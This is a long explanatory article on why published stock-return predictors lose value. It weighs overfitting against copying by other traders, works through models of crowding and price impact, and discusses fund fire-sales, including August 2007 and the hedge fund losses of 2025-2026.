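These figures are in basis points a month for equally weighted portfolios. The ranges for other countries come from 16 ways of grouping and averaging the markets. The United States was the only country with a reliable decline after publication. In the foreign markets, the change ranged from a fall of about 5 basis points to a rise of 15.

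Jacobs and Müller conclude that the predictors reflect mispricing, and that barriers to trading preserve it abroad. Many countries restrict short selling. Accounting data can be harder to obtain and compare, and investors may face currency risk, disclosure rules or mandates that keep them in their home market. An American fund that reads about a predictor can trade on it cheaply in New York, but the same trade abroad may not be worth the trouble.

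Several of their results support this. After publication, returns fell by about 15 basis points more in countries that allowed short selling than in countries that did not. Predictors also earned more when they relied on shares that were costly or risky to trade, both in the United States and abroad. If the predictors were due to luck, their returns would not depend on how hard the shares were to trade.

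Jacobs and Müller also tested predictors that traders should have found attractive abroad. They kept only those that had earned at least 50 basis points a month both in the United States and abroad, with similar returns in each, and included only companies larger than the median on the New York Stock Exchange. In this test, foreign returns fell by 25% to 38% after publication, compared with 76% to 82% in the United States. But only three of the twelve foreign declines across all the matched tests were statistically reliable. The barriers to arbitrage would have to be high to preserve returns even among the largest companies in Britain or Japan, and Jacobs and Müller could not establish which barriers mattered.

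Overfitting would also produce a decline confined to the United States. The original researchers searched US data for predictors, so luck inflated the US returns. Foreign returns from the same years played little part in the search, so luck inflated them much less. When the original samples ended, US returns fell from 74 basis points to 47, about what the predictors were earning abroad, and luck could account for that entire drop.

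Between the waiting period and the years after publication, US returns fell by another 18 basis points, about a quarter of the original return, while foreign returns hardly moved. A cause shared across countries therefore explains much less of this decline than of the earlier one. This is the study's most persuasive evidence for copying, but it holds only if nothing else changed in the United States alone. The switch to decimal prices, for example, was an American reform.

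Jacobs and Müller use the foreign returns to set an upper bound on the role of luck. Returns abroad after the original samples ended were about two thirds of the original US figure, so luck can account for at most the remaining third. Falck and colleagues tried a similar check with Sharpe ratios. Their strategies kept 11% of their US Sharpe ratio in eight foreign markets before any correction for the smaller number of shares available there, and 41% or 73% afterward, depending on which correction they used.

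Data from before the original samples give a very different answer. Jacobs and Müller cite Linnainmaa and Roberts, who studied 36 accounting-based predictors and found that alpha was about 60% lower both before and after the original samples than during them. Copying can't explain the lower alpha in the earlier years, because the predictors had not yet been published. Linnainmaa and Roberts attribute it to overfitting. Investors may also have treated accounting information differently in those decades, and 36 predictors of one type may not represent the rest. Even so, anyone who attributes most of the later decline to copying has to explain why alpha was about as low before copying was possible.

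Whether copying can remove a return also depends on where the return comes from, and the evidence on this is clearer. Chen and colleagues read the original papers and found risk-based explanations for 34 of the 173 predictors. If Cochrane's argument applied to these 34, their returns should have lasted. Instead they fell by 66%, compared with 43% for the others, although the difference was only marginally significant. These returns may have come from mispricing rather than risk, or the risks may have changed.

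### Early holders gain while a strategy spreads

All of these studies measure returns, which can include the one-off price gains that Penasse describes. Those gains are easy to spot when they come in a single jump, but a strategy that spreads over several years can appear to perform well throughout.

Suppose a strategy has an alpha of 6% a year and its shares typically stay mispriced for three years. If investors come to accept one percentage point less alpha a year, they will pay about 3% more for the shares, because they give up one point in each of the three years. Now suppose copying reduces alpha from 6% to 2% over four years, with no luck and no other changes.

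| Year | Alpha at the start | Alpha at the end | Gain from rising prices | Measured alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% | 0% | 6% |
| 2 | 6% | 5% | 3% | 9% |
| 3 | 5% | 4% | 3% | 8% |
| 4 | 4% | 3% | 3% | 7% |
| 5 | 3% | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| 6 | 2% | 2% | 0% | 2% |

Over the first five years, the strategy appears to earn 7.2% a year, more than it did before anyone copied it. Someone who joins in year 6 because of that record will earn 2%.

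The same effect can make copying look like overfitting. If the researcher's data cover years 1 to 3, the measured alpha is 7.7%, although new buyers could never have expected more than 6%. The extra 1.7 points disappear later, as they would if they were due to luck. An outside observer who compared 7.7% with 2% might reasonably attribute part of the fall to a lucky sample, even though copying caused all of it.

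Penasse's average error of 1.4% a year is about 12 basis points a month. McLean and Pontiff found a total decline of only 15 basis points in the waiting period, so price gains on this scale could seriously distort the split between luck and copying. But his estimate covers only the most studied anomalies. The effect should also be smaller for signals that fade within weeks, because a lower alpha then has little time to add up. In the University of Luxembourg's *Understanding Alpha Decay with Prof. Julien Pénasse* (2022), he warns that new and popular products may also show misleadingly high returns at first, including ESG funds, which select companies on environmental and social grounds.

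### Dividing the decline

Even with perfect data, the shares of the decline attributed to each cause might not add up to 100%. Suppose a predictor would lose 5 points from publication alone, because trading on it is expensive, and 5 points from cheaper trading alone. With both, it loses 25 points, because funds now know about the signal and can afford to use it. Removing either cause would make the loss 20 points smaller, so each accounts for 80% of the decline, and the shares add up to 160%.

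Something similar probably happened in the United States. The earnings-surprise ratios held their value for two decades after the idea was published, and predictors in foreign markets that were harder to trade also kept their value after publication. Traders seem to copy a signal only when they know about it and can act on it cheaply. Nobody has run an experiment on these predictors that publishes some signals at random and withholds others, which would at least measure the effect of publication under one set of trading conditions.

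For the average US predictor, luck probably accounts for between a tenth and a third of the original return, though Linnainmaa and Roberts would put it much higher. The best evidence for copying is the extra drop after publication. This drop is roughly a quarter of the original return, both in Jacobs and Müller's data and in McLean and Pontiff's comparison of predictors within the same month. The two studies share 80 predictors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Cheaper trading may also explain some of the drop.

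| Study | Overfitting | Copying | General change |
|---|---|---|---|
| McLean and Pontiff | At most 26% of the original return | At least 32% of the original return | Does not remove the decline after publication |
| Chen and colleagues | Cannot explain the whole decline, since the strongest early signals held up until 2004 | Published signals fared no worse than unpublished ones | Most of the decline coincides with the years after 2004; cause unresolved |
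| Falck and colleagues | 15% of the variation between strategies | About 2% more of the variation | No separate estimate; publication year, which could reflect any of the three causes, explains 30% |
| Jacobs and Müller | At most about a third of the original return | Main cause of the US decline | Does not remove the US decline |
| Linnainmaa and Roberts | Main cause of a fall of about 60% in alpha | Cannot explain the equal fall in earlier years | No estimate in Jacobs and Müller's account |
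| Brogaard and colleagues | No estimate in LeCompte's summary | No estimate in LeCompte's summary | Higher liquidity goes with 61% of the decay |
| Penasse | No estimate | Raises measured returns while a strategy spreads; measured alpha is off by about 1.4% a year | No estimate |

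## How copying removes a trading gain

Copying lowers a signal's return by moving prices. In the earlier example of a share worth $101 that sells for $100, the first buyer might push the price up to $100.40, which leaves the next buyer a gain of only 60 cents. Traders use the term "price impact" for this movement of the price against the buyer. How much gain remains depends on how many traders follow the signal and whether each takes the others' trades into account.

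### From one trader to nine

A simple model makes this precise. Let A be the gain per dollar when nobody trades on the signal, X the total number of dollars that traders invest in it, and k the amount by which each dollar lowers the gain. Then

gain per dollar = A − kX

Suppose A is 60 basis points a month, none of it luck, and each $1 million invested reduces the gain by 0.1 basis points. The gain disappears once traders have put in $600 million, which is the strategy's capacity.

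The only trader with the signal should stop well before that, because the profit, X × (A − kX), is largest when X = A/(2k), or $300 million. Beyond that, each extra dollar earns less than it costs by lowering returns on the money already invested. At $300 million, the trader keeps half the gain, 30 basis points, and makes $900,000 a month.

If other traders copy this strategy exactly, including its size, the gain per dollar is A(1 − n/2), where n is the total number of traders using it. Two traders use up the whole capacity and earn nothing. Three push the price beyond what the shares are worth, and each loses as much as a lone trader would make.

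Traders do better when they account for one another's positions. If the others have invested Y in total, a trader's best position is (A − kY)/(2k). With two traders at $300 million each, the first to react would cut back to $150 million. The second would then move to $225 million, the first would move to $187.5 million, and so on until both hold $200 million. In general, each of n traders ends up with A/(k(n + 1)), and the gain per dollar is A/(n + 1). Economists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium, because no trader can gain by changing position alone.

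| Traders | Gain per dollar, solo position kept | Monthly profit each | Gain per dollar, all adapted | Monthly profit each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | $900,000 | 30 | $900,000 |
| 2 | 0 | $0 | 20 | $400,000 |
| 3 | −30 | −$900,000 | 15 | $225,000 |
| 9 | −210 | −$6.3 million | 6 | $36,000 |

Gains are in basis points per month. The forecast is equally accurate in every row. The unadapted copies lose money because they use a position size that was right for a single trader. Anyone who tests only one copy of a policy before releasing it risks the same mistake, unless users adjust the policy by hand or by retraining.

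Traders who adapt avoid losses, but their combined profit still falls. Nine of them make $324,000 between them, about a third of what one made alone. If they agreed to invest only $300 million in total, they could share the original $900,000, but each would then be tempted to invest a little more.

Lee (2025), in *Not All Factors Crowd Equally*, uses the same kind of price impact to predict how alpha falls over time. Lee gives each of n traders a position of A/(2kn), which maximises their combined profit and leaves the gain per dollar at A/2 however many traders join. Lee calls this a Nash equilibrium, but the gain per dollar at the Nash equilibrium is actually A/(n + 1). This formula still supports the curve Lee wanted. If the number of traders grows steadily, so that n = λt, the gain is A/(1 + λt), which drops quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

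Lee fitted this curve to the Sharpe ratios of eight standard US return series from 1995 to 2024. It fit best for momentum, the strategy of buying shares that have recently done well and selling those that have done badly. For momentum, the curve explained 65% of the variation, against 61% for an exponential curve and 51% for a straight line. It explained only 5% for value, the strategy of buying shares that are cheap relative to the company's accounts. Lee attributes the difference to the fact that everyone computes momentum in much the same way, while investors disagree about what counts as cheap.

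That is plausible, but the test is weak evidence for it. Short-term reversal is as mechanical a rule as momentum, yet the curve explained just 15% of its variation. Each Sharpe ratio covers 36 months, so thirty years of data contain only ten separate observations. Lee also left out the periods when the ratio was negative, which is when the unadapted copies in the table would show up.

### How managers trade when rivals know the same thing

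Di Mascio and colleagues provide better evidence that traders adapt, because they could see every trade in the portfolios they studied. A manager who has spotted an underpriced share usually buys it slowly, to keep the price from rising too soon. On average, managers had bought a third of their eventual position after one month and half after two, and took about eight months to reach 90%.

A trader who buys slowly risks losing the cheap shares to a rival with the same information. In a 1992 model by Craig Holden and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, competition between two traders who have identical information and can trade continuously eliminates their gain at once. If their information only partly overlaps, they trade faster than one trader would, but the price still takes time to adjust.

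Di Mascio and colleagues looked for this race in their data. They used the number of analysts as a proxy for informed rivals, and agreement among the analysts' price targets to measure how similar the rivals' information was. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of analysts was associated with 16% to 25% larger purchases in the first three months and smaller purchases later. It was also associated with a 30% to 40% lower alpha in those first three months.

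Similar information had about as large an effect on alpha. When price targets were one standard deviation more spread out, alpha in the first three months was 31% to 38% higher. But purchases were only 1% to 5% smaller, and that difference was not statistically significant in some versions of the test.

Managers bought more shares of heavily covered companies in the early months. If alpha were lower simply because these companies were priced more accurately, without any race, managers should have bought fewer. A shortage of cash does not explain the slow buying either, because managers didn't trade in larger amounts when clients unexpectedly sent them money.

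Copies of a single policy are close to the extreme case in the 1992 model, since they receive the same signal at the same moment. Traders with different signals reduce each other's profits much less. Suppose two traders each place orders of size x in many stocks. If their orders are identical, the total order is 2x, and price impact costs them k(2x)² = 4kx² per stock. If their orders are unrelated, they sometimes add up and sometimes cancel, and the cost is 2kx² on average. DeMiguel, Martín-Utrera and Uppal (2021), in *What Alleviates Crowding in Factor Investing?*, call this effect trading diversification and report that mutual fund holdings support their model of it. The number of funds that use quantitative signals is therefore a poor measure of crowding without some measure of how similar those signals are.

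### Why the gain stops short of zero

Trading has other costs besides price impact, such as commissions and the gap between buying and selling prices. If these come to c per dollar, traders compete only for A − c, and the gain before costs settles at

c + (A − c)/(n + 1)

With nine traders and trading costs of 5 basis points a month, 10.5 of the original 60 basis points remain. In shares that are hard to trade, where the cost might be 25 basis points, 28.5 remain. More traders would push the remaining return down towards the trading cost, but never below it. If the cost is above 60 basis points, nobody trades and the signal keeps its full measured return indefinitely. Most studies of published predictors measure returns before costs, so some of the return that survived publication may never have been available to anyone.

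Traders also have to pay for data, computers and staff, however much they invest. Let F be this fixed cost per month, and set c aside. New traders will join until each one's profit, A²/(k(n + 1)²), has fallen to F. The gain per dollar is then

√(kF)

With F at $36,000 a month, nine traders can cover their costs, and 6 basis points remain. If the shares are less liquid, so that each dollar moves the price four times as far, only four traders can cover their costs, and 12 basis points remain. A does not appear in the formula, so at the original liquidity, doubling the signal's strength would bring in ten more traders and still leave 6 basis points.

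Grossman and Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that competition cannot remove the whole trading gain when information is costly. If prices already reflected all information, nobody would pay to collect it, and then prices could not reflect it.

In Grossman and Stiglitz's 1980 model, the return on a risky asset has one part that traders can learn about in advance, for a fee, and another part that nobody can predict. Traders who don't pay can infer only some of the information from the price, because random changes in the asset's supply also move the price. As more traders pay, the price reflects more of what they know, and each of them has fewer uninformed people to trade with. Both effects make the information less valuable, so the number of traders who pay stops growing once they are no better off than those who don't.

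When some traders pay and others don't, the price ends up missing a definite share of the information:

1 − ρ² = (e^(2rI) − 1) / q

Here ρ is the correlation between the price and the information, r is the traders' aversion to risk, I is the fee, and q is the variance of the predictable part of the return divided by the variance of the unpredictable part. If q is 1 and r × I is 0.05, the price does not reflect about 10.5% of the variation in the information. Halving the fee reduces this to 5.1%. More random movement in supply does not change the result, because it hides informed trading and so attracts just enough new informed traders to offset the effect.

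If a trading gain only compensates traders for the cost of finding and using a signal, most of it should disappear after publication, because a journal article makes the signal almost free to learn about. A small return could survive to cover the cost of cleaning data and running the strategy, but these costs seem unlikely to explain why McLean and Pontiff's average predictor kept half of its return.

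### Money follows success

A gain can also shrink without a second trader, because a successful fund attracts more money. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) starts from two facts that seem to conflict. Investors move their money into funds that have done well, yet past success hardly predicts future success. Many researchers concluded from this that the successes were luck and the investors irrational.

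Berk and Green argue that managers differ in skill, but a manager's skill earns less per dollar invested as the fund grows, because larger trades move prices more. Nobody knows a manager's skill at first, so investors estimate it from past returns and add money until they expect to do no better than in an index fund.

If a manager can beat the index by 5% a year before costs, investors will add money to the fund until that gain is gone. Suppose the manager charges a 1% fee, and trading costs are 1% of the fund a year for each $100 million it holds, so 2% at $200 million. The fund then grows to $400 million, where trading costs of 4% and the fee use up the whole 5%. If a good year raises the estimate of the manager's skill to 6%, the fund grows to $500 million, and investors again expect to earn no more than the index.

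The manager of this fund would earn more by trading actively with only $250 million and putting the rest in the index. That amount is A/(2k), the lone trader's position from the earlier model. After costs of 2.5%, the active part earns 2.5% more than the index, or $6.25 million a year. Investors will add money until the fund reaches $625 million, when the 1% fee equals that gain. They still gain nothing over the index, but the manager collects $6.25 million instead of $4 million.

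The strategy still produces $6.25 million a year, but all of it goes to the manager. An outside observer would see a fund with no alpha and might conclude that the strategy had stopped working. Berk and Green (2002) fitted a working-paper version of the model to data on fund flows and survival, and found the data consistent with 80% of active managers having enough skill to cover their fees. That figure comes from the model, not from measuring skill directly.

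One test of the theory is whether bad funds keep doing badly when investors leave their money in. Withdrawals would shrink those funds, and their returns should then recover. *Return Persistence and Fund Flows in the Worst Performing Mutual Funds* (Berk and Tonks, 2007) found that poor performance persisted among funds that had done badly two years in a row, and traced this to investors who did not withdraw. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)* (Farnsworth, 2025) argues that Berk and Green's model incorrectly accounts for how investment gains and losses change a fund's size. The example above avoids this problem because it considers only a fund that has already reached its final size.

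### Risks that keep traders away

In the cases so far, traders knew that the price would move in their favor. In *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny considered what happens when it may first move against them. Arbitrage here means trading to profit from a mispricing, and professional arbitrageurs mostly invest other people's money.

Suppose a share worth $100 sells for $90. A manager buys it, and the price falls to $80 before recovering. The available gain has grown from 11% to 25%, so this is the time to buy more. But the clients see a loss of 11%. They can't easily tell a good trade that needs time from a bad one, and some withdraw their money, which may force the manager to sell. Knowing this, a careful manager will invest less at $90. The mispricing then lasts longer, even though the manager knows about it and can trade cheaply.

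Risk and trading costs are standard explanations for why alpha survives publication. Gonçalves, Loudis and Ogden (2025), in *Out-of-Sample Alphas Post-Publication*, add that investors do not know how much of a newly published strategy to hold. Alpha indicates how much a strategy could improve a market portfolio if the investor combines the two in the right proportions, which depend on future returns.

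Suppose the market has a Sharpe ratio of 0.40 and an unrelated strategy had one of 0.69 in the original data. An investor who trusts both figures will take more risk in the strategy than in the market. If the strategy's ratio then falls to 0.11, the median Chen and Welch found among larger companies after 2005, the combined portfolio has a ratio of about 0.30, which is worse than the market alone even though the strategy still has a positive alpha. An investor who knew the strategy's new ratio could have raised the portfolio's ratio only to 0.41.

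Gonçalves and colleagues tested 177 published strategies in this way. Average alpha after publication was clearly positive when they used hindsight to calculate how much of each strategy to hold, but close to zero (t-statistic 0.38) when they used only data from before publication. Allowing for the usual decline after publication made little difference, so investors' overly high expectations don't fully explain the result. The returns of a single strategy are also too noisy to work out how much of it to hold.

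Professional funds can reduce this problem by combining many strategies and scaling down the estimates for each one. Earlier work that Gonçalves and colleagues cite found that such funds can do much better than the market. But in their own model, scaling down the estimates makes these funds trade too cautiously to remove the remaining alpha. This explanation relies on the model, and the data do not show how large the effect is compared with trading costs.

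### When traders cannot count the copies

The adapted traders in the first table knew how many others there were. Stein (2009), in *Sophisticated Investors and Market Efficiency*, asked what happens when traders don't know this. He called a strategy unanchored if a trader cannot easily tell from prices how many others are making the same trade. Kondor and Zawadowski (2020), in *Leaning in crowded markets*, describe the result as a coordination problem in which managers with similar strategies impose costs on one another.

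If each trader in the earlier example of a signal worth 60 basis points thinks there are either two or eight traders in total, with equal odds, the average is five. The best position is then $100 million, the same as it would be with five traders.

| Actual number of traders | Total invested | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $200 million | 40 basis points |
| 8 | $800 million | −20 basis points |

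Each trader expects to earn 10 basis points, so taking part makes sense. Yet half the time, their combined buying pushes the price past the true value, even though nobody has misjudged the signal or the odds. If they knew how many of them were trading, they would each hold either $200 million or about $67 million, depending on the number, and the price would never overshoot.

Value strategies avoid much of this problem. When others buy a cheap share, its price rises and the next value investor buys less of it. But when momentum traders buy a share that has risen, they push its price up further and strengthen the signal to buy. A trader who sees a price go from $100 to $104 cannot tell how much of the rise reflects good news about the company and how much came from earlier momentum traders.

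Lou and Polk (2022), in *Comomentum*, estimated the size of the momentum crowd without seeing anyone's trades. If many traders buy the same group of shares at the same time, those shares should rise and fall together more than their businesses explain. Each month, Lou and Polk took the tenth of US shares with the highest returns over the previous year and the tenth with the lowest. They removed the part of weekly returns explained by the market, company size, value and industry, then measured how closely each share's remaining returns followed those of the rest of its group. They called the average for the two groups comomentum. It ranged from 0.04 to 0.24, with a mean of 0.09.

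Comomentum was higher after momentum had performed well and when hedge funds managed more money, as we would expect if it measures crowding. Lou and Polk then sorted the months from 1965 on into five groups by comomentum and followed the momentum portfolios formed in each group.

| Average monthly return | Least crowded fifth | Most crowded fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Year in which the shares were ranked | 8.50% | 11.09% |
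| First year after | 0.88% | −0.18% |
| Second year after | 0.24% | −0.84% |

The first row shows the past gap between winners and losers, which nobody could have earned by trading on the ranking. That gap was wider when momentum was crowded, and the portfolio lost money over the next two years. In uncrowded times, the portfolio made money and did not later lose it. After four years, the total gap between winners and losers was about the same in both cases. This suggests that the amount of real news was similar and that crowded trading had pushed prices too far.

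Shares can also move together because of a common risk that Lou and Polk failed to remove. Several checks make this explanation less likely. Comomentum did not predict momentum returns between 1927 and 1964, when institutions owned few shares. After 1980, the reversal was much stronger in shares with high institutional ownership. Comovement among the same shares in the year before the ranking, when momentum traders had no reason to hold them as a group, did not predict their later returns.

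The comparison with value is stronger evidence, because a general problem with the method should affect both strategies alike. Lou and Polk built the same measure for value shares and found the opposite result. Value earned 1.17 percentage points a month more in the two years after its most crowded periods than in the two years after its least crowded ones. In their theory, value traders are most active when shares are unusually cheap, and their buying narrows the mispricing without pushing prices past fair value.

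Knowing how much money follows their strategy would help momentum traders, but it might not prevent overshooting. In Lou and Polk's model, overshooting is worse when traders have poor information about this amount. It still occurs when they know the exact amount, because they do not cut their positions enough to offset an inflow of new money.

Researchers disagree about whether crowding also makes large losses more common. Lou and Polk found that momentum lost more than 1% on 22.5% of days in the three months after the most crowded periods, compared with 8.4% after the least crowded. Lee found that from 2001 to 2024, crowded momentum had a very bad month 10.9% of the time, compared with 28.2% for uncrowded momentum. They may be measuring different things. Lee counts momentum as crowded when its recent Sharpe ratio is below the fitted curve, so after poor returns, whereas Lou and Polk's measure,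 comomentum, tends to be high after good returns. Some of Lee's crowded months may therefore be times when many traders had already left.

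## What happens when copies sell at the same time

Copying changes a strategy's risk as well as its average return. Funds that follow the same signal hold many of the same shares, so when one fund has to sell, it pushes prices down and causes losses at the others. If those funds have borrowed money or have rules that limit their losses, they may have to sell too. A strategy can then lose heavily in a few days even though its forecasts are as good as before.

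### How one fund's sale becomes another fund's loss

Suppose funds A and B each hold $100 million of the same shares, each having bought its shares with $25 million of capital and $75 million of loans. Their lenders let them hold shares worth at most four times their capital. Each $1 million of sales lowers the price by 0.1%. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each sale goes through at the old price and the price drops afterwards.

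Fund A loses $5 million on mortgage bonds, which B does not own. A's capital falls to $20 million, so it may hold only $80 million of shares and has to sell $20 million. The price drops by 2%, which costs B $2 million. B now has $23 million of capital and $98 million of shares, but its limit is $92 million, so it has to sell $6 million. A also has to sell again because its remaining shares have lost value.

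| Round | A sells | B sells | Price falls by | B's capital afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.0 million | $0 | 2.0% | $23.0 million |
| 2 | $4.8 million | $6.0 million | 1.1% | $22.0 million |
| 3 | $2.4 million | $3.0 million | 0.5% | $21.5 million |
| 4 | $1.1 million | $1.4 million | 0.3% | $21.3 million |
| All later rounds | $1.0 million | $1.2 million | 0.2% | $21.1 million |

B has lost more than 15% of its capital because of bonds it never owned. Without loans, it could have kept its shares and lost about 2.6%. Even if the price later recovers completely, B gets back only $3.6 million of the $3.9 million it lost, because it now owns fewer shares.

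Let L be the funds' leverage (their holdings divided by their capital), H the total value of their shares, and k the fraction by which each dollar of sales lowers the price. A 1% fall in the price then leads to a further fall, in percent, of

k × (L − 1) × H

After A's first sale, H is about $180 million and the formula gives 0.54, so each round of selling is roughly half the size of the one before. When the result is above 1, the rounds grow until the funds have shrunk or other investors start buying. Doubling either the number of funds or their leverage would push the result in this example above 1.

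The selling can spread without lenders if funds have their own rules to cut positions after a loss, or if clients withdraw their money. When a long-short fund closes its positions, it sells the shares it owns and buys back the ones it sold short. Both trades hurt other funds with the same positions, although the market as a whole may hardly move.

### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several of the most consistently profitable quantitative hedge funds suffered record losses. Press reports put their month-to-date losses between 5% and 30%. The funds kept their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple long-short strategy to work out what might have happened.

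Their rule was to buy the shares that had done worse than average the day before and sell short those that had done better. With N shares, the position in each was

−(the share's return yesterday − the average return yesterday) / N

If one stock beat the average by 2% and another beat it by 1%, an investor following this rule would short twice as much of the first. Before trading costs, the strategy earned 1.38% a day in 1995 but only 0.13% a day in 2007.

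This decline matters for risk because funds can make up for lower returns by borrowing more. Khandani and Lo calculated that a fund needed leverage of almost 8:1 in 2006 and almost 9:1 in 2007 to match the strategy's 1998 return. They counted purchases and short sales together, so at 8:1 a fund with $25 million of capital holds $100 million of each. The table shows simulated returns on the same positions with $100 million and $25 million of capital.

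| Date | Return on $100 million of capital | Return on $25 million of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, August 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday, August 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday, August 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday, August 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

At 8:1 leverage, the strategy lost a quarter of its capital in three days. A fund that kept this leverage through Friday would have ended about 7% below its Monday evening level, while one that closed its positions on Thursday night would have missed the rebound and taken the full loss.

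Khandani and Lo infer that one or more large quantitative portfolios were sold off quickly, and that other funds then cut their own positions. The S&P 500 index of large US companies rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so a general fall in the market cannot explain the first losses. The quick rebound suggests that the sellers needed cash and had not learned anything bad about the companies. Losses were especially large in several groups of medium-sized companies, where big quantitative funds probably did most of their trading. The largest companies offered them little profit, and the smallest were hard to trade in bulk.

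Funds that use the same strategy can lose money even if its signal still works. Khandani and Lo imagine many funds that buy shares with odd identification numbers and short those with even ones. The rule doesn't predict returns, but if one large fund closed its positions quickly, every other fund using the rule would lose money.

The simulated strategy loses whenever prices keep moving in the same direction, so its losses suggest sustained buying and selling but don't show who was trading or why. Khandani and Lo suspect that a fund with mortgage losses had to raise cash, but they acknowledge that several managers may have chosen to cut their risk at the same time. They had no access to the funds' trades or loans, so the forced sale is an inference. The daily returns in the table are also simulated, while the share prices and the losses that funds reported are observations.

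Khandani and Lo (2008) looked for more direct evidence in a second paper with the same main title, using about 805 million trades from July to September 2007. Portfolios that bought cheap shares and shorted expensive ones declined steadily in July, which suggests that funds began selling before the crisis week. A simple simulated market-making strategy, which stood ready to buy from sellers and sell to buyers, lost money that week but made money before and after it. Khandani and Lo conclude that some market makers probably withdrew starting on August 8. In the two-fund example, their withdrawal would raise k, so each sale would move the price further. Selling by similar funds may therefore have started the losses without accounting for all of them.

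### Whether crowding predicts crashes

August 2007 is a single episode, and researchers studied it because of the losses. Testing whether crowded strategies crash more often also requires data from crowded periods without a crash. Lou and Polk ran this kind of test for momentum, as did Lee, and they reached opposite conclusions. Both studies inferred crowding from returns.

Barroso, Edelen and Karehnke (2020), in *Crowding and Tail Risk in Momentum Returns*, used large US institutions' quarterly shareholding reports to identify momentum investors, which they defined as institutions whose trades had followed past returns for four quarters in a row. About 10% of institutions qualified in a typical quarter. Random trading would have produced 6.25%, so many of them may have qualified by luck. But 34% of the group qualified again a year later, which suggests that the measure picks up some deliberate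 momentum investing.

Momentum earned less after crowded periods on all six of the study's measures of crowding. An increase of one standard deviation in the measure based on the institutions' assets was associated with a return about 1.2 percentage points lower in the next quarter. Momentum's average return was 3.5% a quarter.

Very bad quarters were also slightly more common after crowding, but the lower average return would explain the increase. Barroso and colleagues compared volatility and two other measures of extreme returns across periods with different levels of crowding. Of 36 comparisons, one showed significantly more risk after crowding and nine showed significantly less. When they measured crowding by the number of momentum institutions, yearly volatility was 32% after the least crowded third of periods and 17% after the most crowded third.

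The study suggests that momentum investors leave when they expect trouble. If so, crowds would be small before a crash even if crowding is dangerous. It also does not test the selling loop, because it leaves out the funding problems that force funds to sell. Quarterly reports would miss most of what happened in August 2007, when prices fell for three days and rebounded on the fourth.

In the same study's model, traders' results depended on their beliefs about copies. In simulations, momentum traders who assumed that the crowd was always its average size lost an average of 2.4% a quarter, with rare but enormous losses. Those who allowed for the chance that other momentum traders had caused a price rise earned 3.0%, and the crashes disappeared.

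The best evidence that crowding makes losses worse comes from periods when funds were already in trouble. Brown, Howard and Lundblad (2022), in *Crowded Trades and Tail Risk*, studied hedge funds' shareholdings and found larger losses at funds more exposed to crowded shares. Swedroe (2019), in *Crowded Trades & Tail Risk*, gives figures from an earlier draft, which covered about 1,500 funds from 2004 to 2016. One of the draft's measures of crowding was the value of hedge funds' holdings in a share divided by the value of an average day's trading in that share. The average rose from about 18 days to 26.

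Crowded shares fell more than standard risk models predicted in 2008 and recovered most of that loss in 2009. Funds that held more of these shares lost more during the crisis. This fits the selling loop, but most of the evidence comes from one crisis. Crowded shares also tended to be harder to trade and to belong to smaller companies, which may make them fall further in a panic regardless of who owns them.

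Over the whole period, the most crowded fifth of shares returned 11.3% a year and the least crowded fifth 8.5%. *Crowded Spaces and Anomalies* (Chincarini, Lazo-Paz and Moneta, 2023) found a similar pattern among all types of institutions, and it was stronger in shares for which well-known predictors implied high or low returns. More crowded shares were also more likely to crash or become hard to sell later.

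These higher returns don't necessarily conflict with the lower momentum returns that Barroso and colleagues found, because that study compared one strategy in crowded and uncrowded times, while the other two compared crowded and uncrowded shares at the same time. Crowded shares may have higher returns because hedge funds pick good shares, or because investors earn more for holding shares that are dangerous in a crisis. Buying by new followers can also raise returns for a while, as Penasse describes.

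Better data on positions might settle some of this. Lee found that crowding inferred from his fitted curve did not predict returns on stock strategies. He contrasts this with work by Kang and colleagues, who measured crowding from traders' reported positions and found that it did predict commodity returns. For now, there is fairly good evidence that crowding worsens losses once funds are in distress, but only weak evidence that it causes crashes by itself.

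### The losses of 2025 and 2026

The finance professor Michael Sury writes in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* that long-short equity funds lost an estimated 4% in less than two months in the summer of 2025, while the broad market rose 8%. He describes the episode as crowded quantitative trading in slow motion and worries that funds using the same few language models could get into trouble faster. But he gives no source for the estimate and no daily figures. The market's 8% gain isn't evidence of crowding either, since many of these funds are designed not to move with the market. Crowding is a plausible explanation, but a run of poor forecasts could have produced the same total loss.

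The evidence is better for a fall in October 2026. Goldman Sachs lends to hedge funds and handles their trades, so it can see what its clients buy and sell. HedgeCo.Net's *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) relays the bank's figures from news reports. Hedge funds were net sellers of about 100 AI-related stocks on five trading days in a row, from October 8 to 14. Most of this selling came from funds closing existing positions. Long-short funds whose managers choose stocks by studying companies lost 2.9% in the week to October 15, but were still up 14.3% for the year.

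Quantitative long-short funds and multi-strategy funds both lost roughly 1% on one day that week. Between the Covid crisis and the end of 2025, there was no day when these two groups and the stock pickers all lost more than 0.8%. In 2026 there were three, on February 4, July 28 and October 15. On October 26, Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst daily losses since Covid as tech rout deepens* reported another widespread fall.

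Goldman's data show directly that many funds sold similar shares at the same time, which Khandani and Lo could only infer for 2007. The data do not show that one fund's sales forced the next fund to sell. South Korea's main share index fell more than 7% on October 15, so bad news about AI companies could have led funds to sell independently. The shared losses show that the funds were exposed to the same risk, but the evidence that crowding caused those losses is weaker than for August 2007, when quantitative funds lost heavily while the wider market rose.

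### Why a rare strategy's record understates its risk

A strategy's past losses reflect how many funds followed it at the time. In August 1998, Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. Khandani and Lo ran their simulated strategy through those weeks and found no sign of stress. Someone testing it in early 2007 could have concluded it was safe in a financial crisis. But by then, long-short equity funds in one large database managed more than $160 billion and probably used more leverage than in 1998. More funds also combined stock trading with bonds and loans, so losses in one market could force sales in another.

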